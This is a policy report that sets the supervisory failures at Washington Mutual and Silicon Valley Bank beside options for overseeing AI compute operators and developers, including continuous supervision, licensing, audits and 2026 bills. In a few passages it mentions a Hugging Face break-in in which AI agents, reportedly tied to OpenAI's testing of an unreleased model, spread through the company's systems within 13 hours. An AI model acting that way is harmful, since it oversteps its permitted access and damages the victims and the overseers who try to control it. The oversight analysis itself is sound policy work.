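Washington Mutual failed in 2008 and Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, both while examiners were supervising them. Supervisors normally keep their findings confidential, but official investigations later published much of what the examiners knew and how they responded.

### Washington Mutual

The collapse of Washington Mutual (WaMu), a Seattle savings institution with more than $300 billion in assets, was the largest bank failure in American history. Its main supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), examined it every year and moved to continuous supervision in 2007. The FDIC, which insured its deposits, also kept one examiner on the bank full-time.

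In 2005 WaMu's managers decided to make riskier mortgages. They expected to earn more than ten times as much from selling a subprime loan as from selling a government-backed one. Many borrowers did not have to prove their income. At the end of 2007, nearly half the home loans the bank held were option ARMs, the low-payment mortgages that Countrywide also sold.

The examiners noticed problems at Washington Mutual and sent the bank 545 findings in 193 memoranda between 2003 and 2008, according to *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), a joint report by the inspectors general who audit the Treasury and the FDIC.

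| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2004 | The bank approved home loans carelessly, partly because of its sales culture | The OTS gave it a composite rating of 2 |
| 2005 | The strong housing market could be hiding bad loans | The OTS kept the rating at 2 |
| 2006 | Checks on most borrowers had improved, but not on those with poor credit | The OTS kept the rating at 2 and at first refused to let extra FDIC examiners in |
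| 2007 | Fourteen employees oversaw more than 34,000 outside mortgage brokers | The OTS kept the rating at 2 |
| February 2008 | The bank had begun to lose money | The OTS lowered the rating to 3 and asked the board to promise improvements |
| August 2008 | The FDIC thought the bank needed $5 billion more capital | The FDIC argued for a 4, and the OTS disagreed |
| 7 September 2008 | Depositors had been leaving since July | The OTS signed an informal agreement with the bank |
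| 18 September 2008 | Depositors were withdrawing billions after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed | Both agencies agreed on a 4 |
| 25 September 2008 | The bank could not raise money fast enough | The OTS closed it |

The OTS examined WaMu at length, spending about 17,800 hours on the 2003 examination and 31,500 on the one that began in January 2007. Examiners told the inspectors general that lowering the score for asset quality would have been hard while the bank was profitable and its borrowers were paying. Under the agency's own handbook, however, profitable loans were not enough to justify a good score. From 2005 to 2007, while examiners repeated their criticisms, WaMu made almost $618 billion in home loans.

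The OTS relied largely on WaMu's own database to track whether the bank had fixed each problem. The inspectors general picked out 39 serious criticisms that appeared to be unresolved, and the OTS needed considerable time to determine their status. When examiners found a major problem, WaMu would often replace the manager responsible and ask for time for the new one to fix it.

When the OTS finally acted, it let the bank soften the terms. A WaMu officer drafted the promise that the bank's board made in March 2008. Two OTS officials objected that the draft required no specific corrections, but their regional director approved it. The September agreement took more than two months to negotiate, and WaMu got the OTS to drop a proposed outside review of the board. The OTS never issued a formal order over the bank's lending, although it had issued one over money-laundering controls in October 2007.

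Washington Mutual (WaMu) paid 12 to 15 per cent of the fee income of its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Financial Planning's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin Blames OTS Execs* reports that at a Senate hearing in 2010, Senator Carl Levin cited an email in which the head of the OTS called WaMu's chief executive "my largest constituent, asset-wise". The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu* describes the Senate subcommittee's findings as bipartisan and similar to those of the inspectors general. The email suggests that the OTS was too close to the bank but does not prove that fees influenced the agency's rating of it.

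### The dispute with the FDIC

The FDIC scored WaMu separately for the risk it posed to the insurance fund. It lowered this score slightly in 2004, again in mid-2007, and to the worst level by mid-2008. The score did not affect WaMu's insurance premiums, which depended mainly on its capital and the OTS rating. The bank paid no premiums from 2003 to 2006, because the fund was full and the rules exempted well-rated banks. It then used a credit from Congress to cover most of its premiums for 2007 and early 2008.

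The FDIC had to show the OTS that WaMu posed a high risk before it could send more examiners, but it needed the bank's records to assess that risk. The OTS refused the FDIC's request in 2006 and partly relented two months later. In 2007, the OTS let FDIC examiners in but would not let them read the home-loan files.

Better access might not have changed the outcome. The FDIC accepted the rating of 2 until 2008, because the risks it saw had not yet produced losses. Its examiners said that nobody could have predicted how sharply house prices would fall.

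By the summer of 2008 the FDIC wanted tougher action and could in theory have taken it alone. But it would first have had to recommend action to the OTS and allow 60 days for a response, then persuade its own board, whose members included the head of the OTS. A faster route for emergencies also needed the board's approval. FDIC officials decided it was easier to keep pressing the OTS to change the rating.

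WaMu met its capital requirements until the day it closed, so the automatic restrictions on weak banks never applied. The FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase at no cost to the insurance fund. The inspectors general accept that nobody can know whether earlier action would have saved WaMu, but think a formal order in 2006 or 2007 might have reduced its losses.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and start-ups. It had relatively few risky loans but held about twice the share of government-backed bonds that similar banks did. These bonds were very unlikely to default, but they lost value when interest rates rose. Their average *duration*, a measure of this sensitivity, was 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point in rates would reduce their value by roughly 6 per cent. The rules let SVB leave these losses out of its regulatory capital unless it sold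 the bonds.

Insurance did not cover 94 per cent of its deposits, compared with about 45 per cent across the industry. Its depositors therefore had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. Tarullo, drawing on reviews by the Federal Reserve and its inspector general, describes how the trouble developed:

- **2021:** SVB passed $100 billion in assets, having quadrupled in size in a few years.
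- **2022:** The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by 0.75 points at each of four meetings. Start-ups could raise less money and began to spend their deposits. SVB gave up its protection against rising rates and had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed.
- **July 2022:** A new requirement to hold enough cash for 30 days began to apply to SVB, and the bank fell short. Its managers called the shortfall "operational", and supervisors took no action.
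- **December 2022:** SVB crossed the threshold for a stricter liquidity rule. Its accounts showed $15 billion of shareholders' equity, but at market prices the figure would have been about minus $3 billion.
- **8 March 2023:** The bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and was trying to raise capital.
- **9 March:** Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. That evening SVB told regulators that it expected to lose another $100 billion the next day.
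- **10 March:** Regulators closed the bank.

WaMu's depositors had taken eight days to withdraw $16.7 billion after Lehman collapsed. SVB lost more than twice as much in a single day.

SVB's supervisors concentrated on how it managed liquidity and paid too little attention to how much cash it could raise. They seem to have found SVB's bonds reassuring because the borrowers were safe. When the bank's own models gave alarming results, it changed the models' assumptions instead of its business, and supervisors did not respond quickly or firmly. They were also slow to issue findings and to lower the bank's ratings.

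Regulators closed Signature Bank within days. It had also grown quickly and relied on large uninsured deposits, many of them from the cryptocurrency industry. The FDIC later admitted that it had struggled to staff its examination team there and that the team lacked experience. First Republic failed more than a month later. It had a smaller share of uninsured deposits and less exposure to interest rates, but its depositors had seen the other two banks fail. Tarullo thinks it might have survived without those failures.

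### Four kinds of supervisory failure

A supervisor can fail in several ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Failure | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Not seeing the danger | SVB's examiners underestimated what rising interest rates would do to its bonds | More expertise and independent data |
| Seeing it but not acting | The OTS criticised WaMu's lending for years and kept its rating at 2 | Penalties that start automatically if a problem persists |
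| Acting too slowly | The OTS took more than two months to agree terms with WaMu | Deadlines for each decision |
| Lacking a usable power | The FDIC needed the OTS's consent to send more examiners to WaMu | A direct legal right to records, and a quicker emergency procedure |

These categories overlap. The OTS saw WaMu's careless lending but did not foresee how much the bank would lose. Outsiders cannot tell whether SVB's examiners hesitated or their superiors held them back, because the official reviews contain little about internal discussions.

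More examiners would have helped most at Signature. At WaMu, they might simply have written more findings for the bank to ignore.

The OTS gave WaMu a 2 for Management until mid-2008. Even under the existing system, then, the Management score gives no warning if examiners are unwilling to lower it. This matters for the 2026 dispute over how examiners rate managers, in which *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* (Rossi, 2026) objects that the changes would reduce scrutiny of management.

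### Why Tarullo expects the failures to recur

Tarullo thinks supervision will keep failing from time to time, whichever party runs the agencies. The problems at the three banks that failed in 2023 lasted several years, under appointees of both Republican and Democratic presidents. He believes that lenient leaders make these failures of supervision more likely, but that even leaders who want strict supervision can discourage examiners from doing their most important work.

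He begins by arguing that an agency's leaders can more easily see when an examiner is too harsh than when one misses a problem. If an examiner is too harsh, the bank will complain to the agency or to a sympathetic member of Congress. If an examiner misses a flaw in the bank's risk model, the leaders may not find out until an economic shock causes losses years later. Outsiders can't help much either, because they can't see a bank's bad loans the way a factory's neighbours may notice a polluted river.

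Leaders cannot follow everything examiners do, so they tell examiners what to check. They might choose commercial property one year, cybersecurity the next and liquidity procedures the year after. Each choice may be sensible, but the list keeps growing, and examiners who want to protect their careers will work through it before they investigate anything else.

Stricter leaders may add items to examiners' checklists, which leaves less time to look for unlisted dangers. Tarullo calls this a paradox, because finding new dangers is the main reason to have examiners as well as rules. A checklist can also make examiners too demanding about minor points. They may issue a written finding just to show that they checked something, or insist that a bank follow a standard procedure when its own works just as well. Banks can therefore be right that examiners waste banks' time, even while those examiners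 miss serious risks.

Leaders who want lighter supervision can achieve it without publicly changing any rules, by demanding more proof before they approve a penalty. Tarullo thinks the inspector general's account suggests that this happened at SVB. A bank can ignore an examiner once it learns that the examiner's superiors will not support them.

The evidence that checklists crowd out judgment is limited, though the idea is plausible. Tarullo relies partly on conversations with supervisors, which he admits are not scientific. He also points out that the Federal Reserve's internal reviews after the 2008 crisis contained many of the same criticisms as the reports on SVB. The repetition shows that the problems are hard to fix, but political pressure or a shortage of skilled staff could also explain it.

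The Federal Reserve has tried to overcome the problem at the eight largest American banks. Examiners from different teams serve on joint committees with economists and market specialists, where they can raise a worry informally before they have enough evidence for a finding. Some staff told Tarullo that the system had become rigid. Extending it to thousands of smaller banks would require far more experts than the agencies have.

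### How much of the blame belongs to supervisors?

Supervisors can reply that confidentiality hides their successes, while a big failure brings an official investigation. Investigators also know the outcome, so a decision that looked reasonable at the time can later seem foolish. Tarullo accepts both points and agrees that supervision makes banks safer overall, as the statistical research suggests. But he questions whether it is effective enough when three of the country's 25 largest banks can fail within a few weeks.

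Another reply is that some bank failures are acceptable. A bank could avoid almost all risk by holding only Treasury bonds, but it would make no loans to households or businesses. Supervisors who tolerate some risk must therefore expect some failures. This is a good defence when a small bank fails and the insurance fund covers the loss. It is less convincing for SVB, because the government feared the consequences of its failure enough to protect uninsured depositors too.

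Weak rules were also partly to blame. SVB's capital looked healthy because the rules let it leave out the losses on its bonds. Examiners could have confronted the managers more easily if the bank had been breaking a capital rule. But supervision is supposed to catch risks that the rules miss, and anyone who compared the bonds' market value with the bank's equity could have seen this one.

Politicians also make strict supervision difficult. Tarullo quotes Timothy Long, then the OCC's chief bank examiner, who said after the 2008 crisis that it was hard to "tell people to stop lending" during a boom. Few voters worry about a bank's risk controls while credit is cheap. This may help explain why the OTS waited, but the agency already had legal power to issue an order, and its own policy called for one when a bank broke its promises.

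### Which failures would recur at compute operators?

No published study appears to apply these cases to compute operators, so the comparison here is this report's own. The most likely failure is that examiners would see a problem and not act. A neocloud with poor customer checks could go years without a known incident, and its managers would cite that as proof that the checks were good enough. The OTS accepted a similar argument from WaMu but changed its mind when the bank began to lose money. A compute regulator might not get that warning, because an operator could stay profitable until a customer caused a catastrophe.

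An automatic penalty would help. For example, if examiners criticised the same control in two consecutive annual examinations, the operator could not add chips until it fixed the problem. The head of the authority could waive this restriction, but only by signing a written explanation.

At WaMu, a rule like this would have limited growth from September 2004, when the OTS criticised the bank's home lending for the second year running and before the bank adopted its riskier strategy. The limit might have ended in 2006, when examiners judged that the lending had improved. The rule would also give everyone involved a reason to describe an old problem as a new one. WaMu stopped marking repeat findings in its database in 2006, so a compute authority should keep its own list of findings and decide which are repeats.

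Examiners would also miss more at a compute operator than at a bank. Financial analysts knew about SVB's bond losses from its public accounts, but no comparable public record shows what an operator's tenants are doing. The authority would need fixed tests, such as timing how long staff take to disconnect a customer, and these could become the kind of checklist that worries Tarullo. It could reserve a fifth of examiners' time for concerns that are not on the list. Superiors should judge examiners on how well they investigated these concerns, since most unusual patterns will turn out to be harmless.

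A conflict like the one between the OTS and the FDIC could arise if one agency supervised AI developers and another supervised compute operators. The developers' supervisor might suspect that a company was hiding a training run, while the operators' supervisor held the relevant records and saw no reason to share them. Congress could prevent this by giving both agencies direct access to the records. Either agency should also be able to order a short pause without the other's consent.

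### When the harm cannot be repaid

Most customers kept their savings despite slow supervision, because another bank took over WaMu's deposits and the government protected SVB's depositors. No one could repair the harm from a catastrophic misuse of chips in the same way.

This weakens the argument that some failures are acceptable. If each of ten large operators had a 1 per cent chance per year of hosting a catastrophe, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 63 per cent. Bank supervisors might accept similar odds of a failure among ten small banks, because the insurance fund can repay the depositors. A compute authority should aim for much lower odds, although it could reach zero only by preventing anyone from using the chips.

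A compute authority would also have to act quickly. Regulators closed SVB the day after the run began, when the danger was obvious, but they had spent much longer failing to recognise or respond to its earlier problems. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents spread through the company's systems in less than 13 hours. A compute authority could not wait for an examiner to write a memo and a committee to approve it before stepping in.

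The authority would have to make most of the decision in advance. It could publish the conditions for an emergency pause, such as credible evidence that a tenant's software is attacking another company. The operator would have to disconnect the tenant as soon as those conditions were met. An on-duty official at the authority could also order a pause at any hour, but it would expire after 24 hours unless a senior colleague reviewed the evidence and renewed it.

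Some pauses would be mistakes. If a tenant rents 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a one-day pause would cost $480,000 in rent. The tenant's own losses could be much larger, and patients might be at risk if a hospital relied on those chips. The authority could pay compensation for mistaken pauses and require operators to keep separate emergency arrangements for critical services. It should also publish the number of mistakes each year. Otherwise, its staff might stop using the power after one embarrassing error without anyone outside knowing.

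## Continuous supervision compared with one-time licensing

Continuous supervision costs far more than a one-time licence, and examiners watching Washington Mutual and Silicon Valley Bank did not prevent either failure. Two authors still recommend it for AI. Wills argues for supervising the companies that develop the most advanced models. Michael Bennett builds on Wills's work in an essay on the online forum LessWrong and explains why supervision should be continuous, with some officials assigned to a single company.

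### The argument for continuous supervision

Their combined argument has five premises:

1. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules would soon be out of date, and an inspection on a fixed date could miss a new danger.
2. Companies can adapt to fixed rules and predictable reports, obeying the wording while defeating the purpose.
3. Governments know much less about the technology than the companies do.
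4. An accident could do enough damage to justify an expensive form of oversight.
5. Few companies work on the most advanced models, so a government could afford a team for each.

They conclude that officials should see the companies' private information all year and have wide discretion to act on it.

Wills emphasises the speed of change and the government's lack of expertise. He adds that supervisors could learn about a model's new abilities before the company announced them. Bennett raises the problem of gaming and the small number of companies, which he puts at three to six in the United States. He also notes that developers concentrate their safety tests around a model's release, although the most serious future risks may arise earlier, when a company uses an unreleased model for its own research.

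Bennett finds the full combination of supervision, continuous monitoring and dedicated teams only in finance and nuclear power, and accepts that politics may explain its existence there just as well as good reasoning does. He isn't sure what makes an industry prone to gaming its rules. He also assumes, without arguing for it, that the risks from AI are at least comparable to those in these two industries. A reader who rejects that assumption has little reason to support applying the full combination to AI.

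### Do the premises hold for compute operators?

Both authors write about developers, so applying their premises to compute operators takes further analysis.

Only some parts of a compute operation change quickly. A data hall, its power supply and its locks stay much the same for years, but a customer can arrive in a day and change what it runs in minutes. Bennett notes that many industries need close scrutiny of each new product and only light checks afterwards. That approach would suit the building, but supervisors need to check the customers and the staff who vet them far more often.

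Operators and their customers could game fixed rules. If a rule required identity checks for anyone renting 1,000 chips or more, a customer could rent 999 through each of two companies. An examiner with access to all the contracts might notice that the same engineer had signed up for both rentals.

The government's lack of knowledge is a weaker reason to supervise compute operators than to supervise AI developers. Officials may know little about how a cloud network works, but an authority could hire outside security firms that understand it. The bigger unknown is what the tenants are computing, and often the operator doesn't know either. According to *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, supervision should be used only if it could achieve its objective. Supervising operators could improve security and customer checks, but it might not prevent misuse that the operator cannot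 see.

The high stakes at a large cluster justify supervising the operator only to the extent that the operator could prevent harm. If another agency already supervised the developers, it might catch many of the same dangers, so a second team of supervisors at the operator would add less.

The last premise holds for hyperscalers but not for the industry as a whole, which has many smaller operators and no reliable count of them. Cost also varies between the two groups. Interconnected's *AI Is Turning Clouds Into Banks* points out that hyperscalers already serve large banks and are used to their audit requirements. A neocloud that has served only AI developers would have more to learn.

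### What a one-time licence does better

Before spending billions of dollars, an operator wants to know what the government requires. *From Principles to Rules* distinguishes broad principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, from specific rules that name the test a system must undergo. A one-time licence can rely on specific rules because the authority applies them once, to a site it can inspect. Wills concedes that a company under continuous supervision may not always know how to comply.

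A single review is also cheap. If four officials, each costing $400,000 a year, spend six months on an application, the review costs $800,000. A dedicated team of 20 at the same rate costs $8 million a year, or $80 million over a decade. Even if the operator built ten sites in that decade, reviewing them all would cost a tenth as much as the team.

One-time licensing also makes equal treatment easier. Two applicants can compare the decisions they receive with the same published conditions, and a court can check whether the authority applied them consistently. Bank examiners are less consistent, as the gap between state and federal ratings shows. Ongoing discretion also lets officials punish a company for unrelated reasons. An administration that disliked an operator's owner could order examinations every month and justify them as supervision. Wills lists arbitrary and biased decisions among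 the drawbacks of his own proposal.

Finally, the government would hold fewer secrets under one-time licensing. A licensing authority needs one application file per site, while a supervisor collects years of incident logs and customer lists that would interest a foreign intelligence service. Bennett suggests having supervisors do their most sensitive work at the company's offices, which reduces the danger, but officials would still know a great deal.

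These are good reasons to license the building once, but they do not apply to staff and customers, who can change after the licence is issued. The licence records only what the authority found on one day. The authority could add annual renewals, notices of change and surprise tests, but it would then be acting as a supervisor and would lose most of the savings from one-time licensing.

Congress also does not have to adopt continuous supervision and licensing together. European officials now oversee Amazon, Google and Microsoft as suppliers, even though, as Shaping Tomorrow's *Inside the Perimeter* (2026) notes, none of them is a licensed financial company. An American authority could likewise start examining existing clusters before working out how to license them.

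### Outside audits and voluntary promises

Some designs use private inspectors in place of government ones. Most of them cover developers.

According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting for the most advanced models. Once in force, these laws bind developers, but they do not target companies that only rent out chips.

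The most detailed federal plan for outside audits is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual independent audit, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" for ongoing assessment. The article estimates that about five companies are in this top tier.

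*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that these verifiers could see unredacted records at any time. This comes close to continuous supervision by a private firm. If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then consider an emergency order. A verifier that used the whole 72 hours would be much too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

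The developer would choose and pay its verifier, which creates the same temptation that fees created at the Office of Thrift Supervision. The Commerce Department would therefore have to check the verifiers' work. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the bill for doing so little to set up the office responsible.

Another option is a self-regulatory body that the industry would fund and the government would supervise, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. A contributor to Lawfare proposed one in April 2026. Google adopted the structure in June, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he wanted it operating by the end of the year. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Such a body could pay its experts well, but it would depend on the industry for money and staff.

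Voluntary arrangements can start sooner than legally required ones. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators resemble resident bank examiners, but the company can end the arrangement and the evaluators have no legal power to order changes.

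Later that month President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable. Some of these companies run their own large clusters, but Amazon, Microsoft and the neoclouds did not sign.

| Design | Who it covers | What it requires | Does it bind? |
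|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Developers | Transparency, safety plans and incident reports | Yes, once in force |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers, in tiers | Annual audits, and ongoing assessment of the largest | Only if Congress passes it |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Outsiders working inside the company | No |
| White House accord | Six companies | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | No |
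| Wills's supervision | Developers above a computing threshold | Access to private information and compliance with officials' decisions | Only if Congress adopts it |

### What the next Congress may do

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame et al., *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). President Trump can still veto their bills, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. His Executive Order 14409 also rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

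No bill now pending appears to create a safety licence for compute operators. Any that has not become law by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The FRONTIER Act has had bipartisan support but may be losing it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill's Republican author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November. Its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would let states keep stricter laws, but she had not published the text by 26 November, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

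The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down certain AI systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have covered that case. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others.

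A more drastic bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written its safety rules. The department would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage of their life. The House version would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the reporting rule proposed in 2024. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the result as a permit system in which developers would give the department complete access to their infrastructure, including data centres.

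An earlier bill, S. 2938 in the U.S. Senate, is closer to one-time licensing. It would ban developers from deploying an advanced system until they met the bill's requirements, with fines of at least $1 million a day. It would also create a testing programme in the Department of Energy.

Bills about data center buildings mostly concern electricity and the environment. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction until Congress passed a series of other laws. It covers sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. The Energy Secretary could inspect these sites, issue subpoenas and publish quarterly reports on matters such as water, noise and wages. The reports would not have to cover security or customers. If Congress added both, the inspection powers would be much more useful to a compute authority.

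Senator Mark Warner's framework also treats models and data centres separately. It would give the government access to advanced models before release and put data centres under different tax and disclosure rules, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on permits and data centres' electricity costs. A law covering operators may therefore be easier to pass if it concerns electricity, although its examiners would be energy specialists.

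### Developers or operators?

Proposals to supervise developers have a longer history. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) called for safety standards, registration and reporting for the companies that build the most capable models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also argues that the law should cover large developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses.

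If Congress could fund only one supervisor, it should start with developers, because they know what they are training and why. It should also let officials supervise developers' work on rented clusters.

That supervisor would miss a criminal running a stolen model, because the criminal has trained nothing and would never register. A compute operator can at least check who is paying and disconnect them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposes identity checks and record-keeping for this reason, and notes that a government can suspend a customer's access to rented chips at any time. A government cannot do this with chips the customer has already bought.

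### Three problems under each design

Three hypothetical cases show where continuous supervision and one-time licensing differ. In the first, a neocloud builds a new site where one tenant can reach another tenant's machines. In the second, a trusted operator could disconnect a customer in six minutes when it got its licence, but has since cut its night staff and now needs nine hours. In the third, a software company that has rented chips honestly for two years starts using them to attack other businesses.

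The table assumes that Congress extends annual audits to operators. The other designs cover the companies described above.

| Design | Insecure new site | Controls that decay | Customer who turns dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time operator licence | Catches it before opening | Misses it | Misses it |
| Annual audit of operators | Catches it, perhaps after opening | Catches it at the next audit | Catches it only by luck |
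| Embedded evaluators | Could catch it if their company uses the site | Could catch it if their company uses the site | Could catch it if the customer is their company |
| White House accord | Could catch it at a signatory's own site | Could catch it at a signatory's own site | Unlikely to catch it |
| Supervision of developers | Could catch it if a developer rents there | Could catch it if a developer rents there | Good chance if the customer is a supervised developer |
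| Continuous supervision of operators | Catches it before opening if combined with entry review | Catches it within weeks if tests are frequent | Sometimes catches it |

The insecure site is the easiest to deal with because testers can find the weakness before any customer moves in. A permanent team would add little at that stage.

The decaying controls are the best argument for continuous supervision. If the night staff leave at a random point in the year, an annual audit would find the problem after six months on average. Unannounced quarterly tests would cut the average delay to about six weeks.

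More frequent visits are less helpful for detecting a dangerous customer. If the customer's attacks last 30 days, a one-day annual visit has about an 8 per cent chance of falling during them, and quarterly visits raise that to 33 per cent. An examiner who visits during the attacks may still see nothing unusual, and automated monitoring could miss them too.

The customer's identity matters more. This customer is an ordinary software company, so no developer supervisor is watching it. If it were a supervised developer, officials who read its internal alerts might notice the change. Instead, the first warning would probably come from a victim, and the outcome would depend on how quickly the operator could trace the attack and disconnect the customer. Examiners could have tested the operator's speed in advance without knowing which customer would turn dangerous.
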